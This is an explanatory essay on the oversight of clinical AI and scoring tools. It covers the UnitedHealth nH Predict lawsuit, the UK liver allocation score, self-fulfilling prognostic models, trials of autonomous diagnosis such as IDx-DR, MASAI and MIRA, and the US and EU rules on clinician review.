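UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older Americans. Some members need weeks of care in a nursing facility after they leave the hospital, and the insurer decides how long it will pay. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his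 leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny care that members' contracts covered. UnitedHealth rejects this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, told Becker's that the program does not make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said that it serves as a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the government's criteria and the terms of the plan.

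#### How a guide could become a rule

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

If the goal applied to each patient, staff would have about five hours of leeway on a 20-day projection. If it applied to an average, an employee who allowed one patient five extra days would have to cut nearly five days from others. Either way, staff could examine every patient carefully and still be unable to act on what they found. The review condition's *d*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, would be close to zero however skilled the reviewer was.

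The complaint's most quoted figure, a 90% error rate, covers only denials that patients appealed, about 90% of which were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,980. The true error rate could be far below 90%, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But the low appeal rate doesn't show that the other denials were right, since many patients in a nursing facility are too ill to fight an insurer.

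Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers give a firmer lower limit. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that these insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so roughly one denial in ten was reversed. The figures cover many kinds of care and do not separate out decisions that involved an algorithm.

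#### What the court has decided

According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the judge let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

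The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how much care to cover, but not the source code. The personnel records are probably more useful than the code, which could show how the program computed 20 days of care but not what happened to an employee who approved 30.

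The court also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company adopted a new contractor and a new program together, so it is unclear how much of the rise the program caused.

In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

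If the insurer's staff almost never departed from the projected stay when the patient's own doctor gave specific reasons for a longer one, they were treating the projection as the decision. Even a close match between projected and actual stays overall would not show this, because an accurate projection would often match a careful clinician's decision.

### A rule whose effects show only across a population

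Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to offer many of its donated livers. Previously, transplant centers received livers by region and chose recipients by estimated need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how they built the scheme from the national transplant registry. One model predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions, and for most patients it determines who gets the first offer. The team simulated who in a separate group of patients would have received livers under the benefit score and under each model alone.

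The aim is to give each liver to the person who would gain the most from it. But the score counts survival only over five years, which can disadvantage younger people. The two patients below are invented.

| | Age 30 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival in the next five years without a transplant | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Expected survival in the next five years with a transplant | 4.6 years | 4.3 years |
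| Gain counted by the score | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 years | 12 years |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain 18 more years of life from it. This could happen even if both survival forecasts were perfectly accurate, because it results from the choice of what to count. Testing the models' accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem.

Clinicians and researchers began to question the scheme in public. In a letter to the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed to the importance of transparency. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were (quoted in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude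 younger patients?*).

Trivedi's statement is a clinician's judgment. The research evidence comes from Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024). In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, they modeled how the score ranks patients of different ages, using test results from people assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit over about 21 years. They report that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. AI Snake Oil presents the study as confirmation of a severe bias against the young.

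In the scheme's favor, Attia and colleagues also report that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after its introduction and that the death rate became about equal across age groups. An auditor who compared waiting-list deaths by age might therefore conclude that the scheme was fair, while one who compared access to transplants or years of life lost might conclude that it was unfair. Which comparison should count depends on whether a scarce liver should go to the person in the most immediate danger or the one who could live longest with it. More data would not settle that question, and the five-year limit implicitly settles part of it.

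A hepatologist with a 30-year-old patient would have trouble seeing any of this. A low score is plausible for one patient, since someone elsewhere may be sicker. She could try a what-if edit, changing the age from 30 to 60 and leaving the test results alone. If the score rose, she would know that her patient's age was lowering it. She still would not know how many young people were losing offers or who was receiving the livers instead.

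### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Suppose a model is used to assess 1,000 seriously ill patients and flags 100 as likely to die. With full treatment, 70 of those 100 would die, and so would 90 of the other 900. The hospital decides that treating the flagged patients is futile and withdraws treatment, and all 100 die, including the 30 who would have survived with full treatment.

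| | Full treatment for everyone | Treatment withdrawn from flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 70 | 100 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged patients who die | 70% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 53% |
| Specificity | 96% | 100% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Thirty people die who would have lived, yet every accuracy measure in the table improves. A hospital that monitored only those measures would conclude that the model had improved.

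#### When this happens

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out the conditions mathematically. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. Their setting is deliberately simple, with one treatment, one outcome and a model that uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients does not change.

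Suppose doctors used to treat everyone, and the new rule withholds treatment from the group with the worse outlook. If the treatment helps both groups, the rule harms the patients who lose it, and the AUC cannot fall. These patients were already more likely to die, and now they die more often while the others do as well as before. The gap between the groups widens, which makes them easier to rank. The model's accuracy before launch plays no part in the proof, so a very accurate model offers no protection. (The proof also requires that some patients in each group survive, so the invented example would fit exactly only if at least one flagged patient lived.)

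van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical cancer center that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy near the end of life. It reserves the treatment for patients with the longest expected survival, who tend to have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation. The center ends up treating people who gain little and withholding treatment from people who would have benefited, and the model continues to rank patients well.

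A change in the AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on what doctors did before:

| Earlier practice | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Stop treating patients with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Start treating patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Start treating high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
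| Treat everyone | Stop treating low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |

The third row describes the usual purpose of a risk score. If the treatment works, high-risk patients do better and become harder to distinguish from the rest, so the AUC falls. A hospital that took the fall as a sign of failure might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

The table is only a guide, because in a real hospital the AUC also changes when the patients or the recording habits change. Doctors also rarely treat everyone or no one, and the proof does not cover mixed practice or models with many inputs. In simulations within their simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling models can arise without extreme treatment effects, in some cases with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. The simulations do not measure how often this happens in hospitals. They mention scores for small-cell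 lung cancer as a real case in which doctors treat less because the prognosis is poor, but they do not show that those scores have harmed anyone.

#### Why calibration gives an ambiguous warning

Calibration does change in the invented example. If the model predicted a 70% risk for each flagged patient, it now underestimates the risk, because all of them die. A careful analyst would notice, but might recalibrate the model to predict 100%. The new predictions would match the outcomes perfectly, and doctors would have even less reason to treat.

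van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not improved any treatment decision. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment neither helps nor harms. If the model had changed anyone's outcome, the old predictions would no longer fit. Such a model could still be useful for telling patients what to expect. But a hospital that introduced it to improve treatment should not take stable calibration as proof of success.

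A prediction can also be recorded as correct because it changed what clinicians did, even if it didn't change the patient's health. The 2026 sepsis study counted cases partly by whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so some patients might have counted as sepsis cases because the model flagged them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the recorded sepsis rate after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

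### What a reviewing clinician could stop

If a score fails to flag a patient who is ill, a clinician can catch the error only if she has some other reason to see the patient. On a hospital ward she usually does, and a nurse who notices confusion or fast breathing can call a doctor whatever the score is. But if a health service uses scores to decide whom to invite for an appointment, no clinician sees the people who aren't invited.

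The situation alleged in the nH Predict case is the easiest for a reviewer to stop, if she has the authority to disagree, enough time to examine the case and no penalty for departing from the projection. Her employer can arrange all of this without changing the software. Patients also need a quick appeal, because a reversal months later may come after they have spent their savings or gone without care.

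When a treatment is scarce, overruling the formula for one patient is a poor remedy, and a lasting correction requires changing the rule. If the hepatologist persuaded the transplant service to give her patient the next liver, someone she knows nothing about would lose it. Patients with the most persistent doctors would benefit. Centers have more discretion over livers donated after the heart has stopped, because these go through a separate process. They could use these livers to help groups that the score disadvantages, but someone would first have to identify those groups.

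A doctor can also interrupt a self-fulfilling prediction by continuing treatment. She might ask a colleague for a prognosis before either of them sees the score, or agree to treat for a few days and then reconsider. But if she follows the rule, she can't learn from experience whether it was right, because every flagged patient dies and each death seems to confirm the prediction. The 30 who could have survived look no different from the other 70, so years of practice under the rule would make her more confident in it.

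### Monitoring after launch

A hospital that uses a score should measure what happens to patients as well as how accurate the predictions are, with a different measure for each kind of harm.

| What to count | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Later diagnoses among patients with a low score or no score | Missed cases |
| How often reviewers depart from the score, and what happens to staff who do | Advice that has become a decision |
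| Access to treatment and outcomes by age, sex and other groups | A rule that disadvantages some patients |
| Treatments given and deaths at each level of score, before and after launch | Predictions that come true because people act on them |

Finding missed cases takes more work than checking alerts. In the heart-failure example at the start, 10 of the 865 patients the model did not flag developed the disease. If the hospital reviewed a random 200 of those patients, it would expect to find two or three of the 10 and would have about a 7% chance of finding none. For a rare outcome, it is better to follow everyone's later diagnoses, including those made at other hospitals. A random sample is still useful for finding patients whose disease nobody has diagnosed.

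Breaking the results down by score can reveal harm that the totals hide. When the hospital in the invented example withdraws treatment, total deaths rise from 160 to 190 per 1,000 patients. The standard error of that difference is about 17, so the hospital could not confidently rule out chance. But among the 100 flagged patients, deaths rise from 70 to 100, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. To make this comparison, analysts would run the model on records from before launch to find the patients it would have flagged.

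Comparing outcomes before and after launch has the same weakness as the Polish colonoscopy study, since other things may change in the same months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model and compare patient outcomes between the two groups. This measures the overall effect of providing the model, including how clinicians respond to the score. Such a trial is expensive, and a single hospital may have too few patients for it. A health system with many hospitals could do something similar by introducing the model at its sites in random order.

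van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from American and European regulators mostly asks developers to monitor predictive performance. This catches a model that has stopped working because the patients or the coding have changed, and hospitals should keep doing it. But it can miss a harmful self-fulfilling model, and it can make a successful one look like a failure.

When a model's performance falls, developers usually retrain it on recent data, which can itself cause harm. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain condition would die under ordinary care. A model flags them, they receive extra treatment, and only 15 die. If developers retrain the model on those results without accounting for the extra treatment, it will predict a 15% risk. If the threshold for flagging patients is 20%, the model will no longer flag them, the extra treatment will stop, and deaths will return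 to 40 per 100. To prevent this, the hospital has to record who received extra treatment because of the score, and developers have to predict what would happen without that treatment.

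## When a system may diagnose without a clinician

Keeping a clinician in charge can prevent some of these harms, but reviews take time, and many places have too few clinicians to examine everyone who is ill. Autonomous diagnostic systems are already used for a few narrow tasks. Whether one is acceptable depends on how often it is wrong, what happens to the patient afterward, and what care the patient would otherwise get.

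### The case for automation

The strongest argument for letting a system diagnose without a clinician is that some patients would otherwise see nobody. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). For these patients, it makes little sense to compare the software with a careful specialist. Even a test that misses one case in eight would find the other seven, which would otherwise go undetected.

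In his Hindustan Times column, Dr Rajiva Gupta says India should use AI to extend primary care where specialists are scarce, but warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. His worry is reasonable, because a government that can offer cheap software may feel less pressure to train and pay doctors. But that risk is a weak reason to withhold a good test from people who need it now.

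Software is also more consistent. A fixed model gives the same result for the same image at the start and end of a shift, and a hospital can measure its error rate on thousands of past cases. Few hospitals know the error rates of their individual doctors. But the model's errors are consistent too. If it misreads one kind of patient, it will do so in every clinic that uses it, and running it again won't catch the mistake as a second doctor might.

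Finally, clinician review can add errors. In four of the seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, clinicians' final decisions were less accurate than the software alone. A hospital that required review for such a task would make more wrong diagnoses, though perhaps not cause more harm, since some errors matter much more than others.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software act alone on some cases and support clinicians on the rest. Choosing which cases the software handles alone is the hard part, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

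### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find it early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member photographs both eyes in an ordinary doctor's office. The software returns one of three results: see an eye specialist, repeat the test in 12 months, or take better photographs.

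Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after four hours of training. The trial compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading center that had more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The system could produce a result for 96.1% of patients.

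Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have retinopathy that needs a specialist. At those rates, the system would flag 87 of them and miss 13. It would also flag about 84 of the other 900. If the clinic instead referred all 1,000 to a specialist who never made a mistake, but only half went, 50 of the 100 would get a diagnosis.

This advantage depends on what flagged patients do next. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous examination at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group was examined within six months, compared with 22% of the second. But only 64% of those the system flagged then saw a specialist. If the same were true in the example, 56 of the 87 would reach one, only slightly more than 50.

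Results for one product are also weak evidence about another. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven commercial algorithms on retinal images from 23,724 American veterans, and sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In India, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 patients from a large screening program and found that its algorithm had a sensitivity of about 97% for severe disease. This result is reassuring, but only about that algorithm in that program. None of these studies measured whether fewer people lost their sight.

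Retinopathy screening comes close to the well-defined problem that Keim and colleagues thought suitable for full automation, and the next step is nearly always the same. The disease also tends to develop slowly, so a missed case may be caught a year later. The main drawback is that the software does not look for other conditions, such as glaucoma, that an eye specialist might have noticed.

### One radiologist instead of two

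In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could be used to select which ones need a second reader. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

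Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due or within two years. The figures below come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), except for the false positives, which come from RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners.

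| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the result. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading, and it did.

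The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Some might never have caused any trouble, and treating those would do only harm. Results from later screening rounds would help to distinguish these two kinds of cancer.

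The clearest benefit so far is less work for radiologists, who did 44% less screen reading in an earlier analysis, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers said that using AI in this way could free radiologists for other tasks and might shorten waiting times. The trial is good evidence for letting software decide which mammograms get a second reader, but it did not test leaving any unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores.

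### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

The FDA cleared an insulin program called UpDoc on December 23, 2025. UpDoc gives patients treatment instructions between appointments without a clinician approving each instruction, but it does not diagnose. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the program calculates how much insulin they should take.

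According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. She might, for example, set the software to add two units every three days while morning readings stay above the target, up to 40 units. The software includes a conversational program, but fixed logic computes the dose, so the same readings always lead to the same instruction.

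The clinician therefore checks the rule once, rather than checking every dose. She can do this because the rule is short and she can work out in advance what it will do. She could not approve RetainEX this way, because nobody can predict the next patient's score by reading its neural networks.

The evidence that UpDoc helps patients is limited. The FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, based on software documentation and tests of whether people could use it safely. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". Digital Health Insights cites a 2023 trial in which the underlying technology improved blood-sugar control and shortened the time needed to reach the best dose, but that trial had only 32 participants and took place before the company existed.

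### MIRA

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) describe MIRA, a far more ambitious system that they built on the language model GPT-4o and tested on emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system. Starting from the patient's main symptom, MIRA can question the patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs, request surgery and admit the patient, with more than 85,000 options in all.

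The cases came from the records of 574 patients at a Boston hospital, each with one of eight diagnoses, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer. A second language model played the patient and answered from the history in the record. The team also asked physicians in Germany to diagnose 311 of the cases, using the same simulated patient and tests.

| | Correct diagnoses in 311 cases |
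|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% |
| Six physicians of mixed experience | 71.1% |

MIRA's lead over both groups was too large to attribute to chance. Across all 574 cases, it was 98.6% accurate for appendicitis but only 72.4% accurate for pneumonia.

#### What the simulation left out

Every patient had one of the eight diseases and had been admitted to the hospital. In a real emergency department, many people with abdominal pain have nothing serious, and the test could not show how often MIRA would diagnose them with a disease they didn't have. The team also kept only cases where the emergency department's diagnosis matched the final one, which removed patients whose illness became clear only later. It excluded another 26 cases because essential information was missing, but doctors at work cannot exclude patients for that reason.

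The simulated patient was unusually helpful because its answers came from a history that a doctor had already organized and written down. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and mention the important symptom last. MIRA also received physical examinations and scans as written findings, so a person had already done much of the interpretation.

The physicians may have been at a disadvantage too. They had to select blood tests one at a time, although hospital systems usually offer standard groups of tests. They requested 28% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA requested 51%. The tedium of selecting tests individually could explain part of that difference, and perhaps part of the difference in accuracy.

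MIRA's safety results come from small samples. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, it admitted all 38 patients who needed to stay in the hospital, but with so few patients, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. Changing the patient's sex in the cases lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.5. The team reports that performance was stable under changes of this kind, and the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but 80 cases are too few to rule out a problem.

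Ferber and colleagues say that agents like MIRA should not currently replace health professionals, and they expect early use to consist of narrow tasks under a physician's review. They did not test physicians working with MIRA, so it is unclear whether that review would help. Physicians who corrected half of MIRA's wrong diagnoses would improve on its accuracy only if they changed fewer than about 7% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

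The Decoder points out that MIRA runs on an outdated base model, so a newer version might well do better. But better answers to the same simulated cases would not show how it performs with real patients.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In 2025, Agweyu and colleagues tested a language model with real patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, though it only advised clinicians. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a program based on GPT-4o. It read the officer's notes during the visit and gave a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful.

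Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the AI Consult software, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate rose by about as much. Because the experts were judging written notes, some of the improvement could reflect better documentation of the same care.

Patients did not clearly do better with AI Consult. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the software (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

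A better diagnosis may not change the outcome. Most of these patients had infections or fevers, and many such illnesses clear up within two weeks whatever the doctor does. Other illnesses need a drug or a specialist the patient cannot afford. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure. So the trial rules out a large short-term effect in these clinics, but not a small or later one.

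#### What the clinicians did with the alerts

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in 284 cases.

These figures give some support to automation, because the officers often set aside advice that the experts considered good. But a system that acted on every alert would also have followed the 42 pieces of bad advice, about one in 24. The study had no third group in which the software acted alone, so it cannot show which arrangement would have been better for patients.

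Some of the benefit also depended on a person in the room. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits the software, which could read her notes but not listen to the chest, with helping her catch it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

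### Who answers for the decision

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that doctors would still have an essential role even if future systems diagnosed more accurately than doctors in every setting. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes their commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine.

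Parsons and Rodman start by distinguishing a diagnosis from a decision about what to do. The 70-year-old woman might have to choose between taking a drug that lowers her risk of heart failure and avoiding the dizziness it causes. With more accurate predictions, she would know the size of each risk, but not which one she should prefer. Trials also tend to leave out patients with several illnesses or unusual circumstances, so good care sometimes means departing from the guideline. They write that "someone must answer for that deviation".

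They think that a person who will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose". This part of the argument is less certain, because fear of blame can make doctors more careful but can also make them order needless tests to protect themselves. The values that matter most are the patient's, and software could ask her about them, though a doctor who knows her may notice when her answers don't fit what she has said before.

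The argument is strong for choices between treatments but weak for retinopathy screening, where nearly all patients with a positive result would want to see a specialist. Whoever sets the screening threshold still makes a value judgment, but makes it once for all patients.

#### The reviewer who absorbs the blame

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object in *Clinician in the loop* that requiring a clinician shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a specialist sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she takes the blame if the software was right.

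The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the accident takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Parsons and Rodman partly answer this by saying that ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision". By that standard, a doctor who clicks "accept" 135 times in a morning is not accountable in any useful sense, even if a court would hold her liable. The hospital would have to make real review possible or stop calling her the decision maker.

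If no clinician reviews a case, someone else has to be responsible for the diagnosis. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. This seems right, since the developer can find and fix faults that a doctor using the product could not see. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that it is unclear who in the US should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong.

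### A scale for autonomy

Liu and Liu's *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (November 2026) defines a five-level scale, A0 to A4. The scale classifies a single task and the action that follows from it, as used in a particular hospital, rather than a whole product. The level depends mainly on whether the software can carry out the action itself and whether a person has to authorize it for each patient. The table applies these two criteria to cases from earlier sections and one invented system.

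| Level | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | A timeline of the woman's visits and drugs | It organizes facts and recommends nothing |
| A1, advisory decision support | A recommendation that she have a heart scan | Her doctor decides and places any order herself |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | A completed order for the scan, ready to send | The software can send it, but only after her doctor approves it for her |
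| A3, bounded delegated action | UpDoc's change to a patient's insulin dose | It takes effect without approval of that dose, within limits the clinician has set |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | An invented system that treats high blood pressure for years and changes drugs and targets as the patient responds | It adapts the plan over time without asking |

The mammography software in the MASAI trial shows why the scale classifies tasks. The software marks mammograms to advise a radiologist, which is A1. It also decides when one radiologist is enough, and that decision takes effect without anyone approving it, which fits A3.

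Most systems today have little independence. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people with a stake in medical AI for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* and concluded that even products promoted as autonomous operate under near-total human oversight. Liu and Liu say that level A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, and they do not treat a higher level as progress.

The scale handles cases like the nH Predict lawsuit poorly. Liu and Liu's description of a system includes how much the software influences the decision, but formal authority determines the system's level. A projection that staff must follow to keep their jobs could therefore count as A1, because a person signs the decision.

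### When US law treats software as a medical device

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States first has to find out whether it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from device regulation. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
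2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The retinopathy system fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs. UpDoc fails the third because it gives instructions to patients. A tool like RetainVis would meet the first two, since it works from codes and dates. Whether it met the others would depend on its recommendations and the quality of its explanations.

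The FDA's guidance on these conditions became more lenient in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a specific disease, as going beyond decision support. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The revision also appears to allow more risk scores. Software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alerts, is still not exempt, because a clinician has too little time to review the basis for its output.

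The guidance also recommends that developers describe the data behind the software, how it reaches its results and how well it performed in testing. Test results could help a doctor judge whether the software's risk scores are calibrated, which a list of contribution scores could not do.

Still, the fourth condition requires only that the software make review possible, so a company can meet it even if every customer accepts every recommendation without reviewing it. If the software counts as a device, the FDA examines it before sale but may not ask for a clinical trial, as UpDoc's clearance shows. The American College of Physicians considers FDA review of AI devices still quite limited and wants health organizations to oversee the software they use, according to a September 2026 summary by epocrates.

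### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in most medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

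These rules do not apply to medical devices yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for AI in regulated products now begin on August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, developers have to follow the existing rules for medical devices.

Article 14 comes closer to requiring real verification, because reviewers must have authority and training. But it requires that people be able to oversee a system, and does not generally require them to check each result. The act's one strict rule of that kind applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and not to diagnosis. Under that rule, two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

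#### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions, which include explicit consent, are narrower for health data. In many of the permitted cases, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

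A hospital may not be able to show that its decisions aren't solely automated just by having a doctor sign them. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defense in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

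The same reasoning could apply to medicine. If a health insurer nearly always refused rehabilitation when an outside company's projection was low, the projection might count as the decision, no matter who signed the letter. But the ruling concerned credit, and a court would still have to decide whether a particular clinical score had that much influence. The argument would be harder to make about a doctor who examines the patient and uses the score as one piece of evidence.

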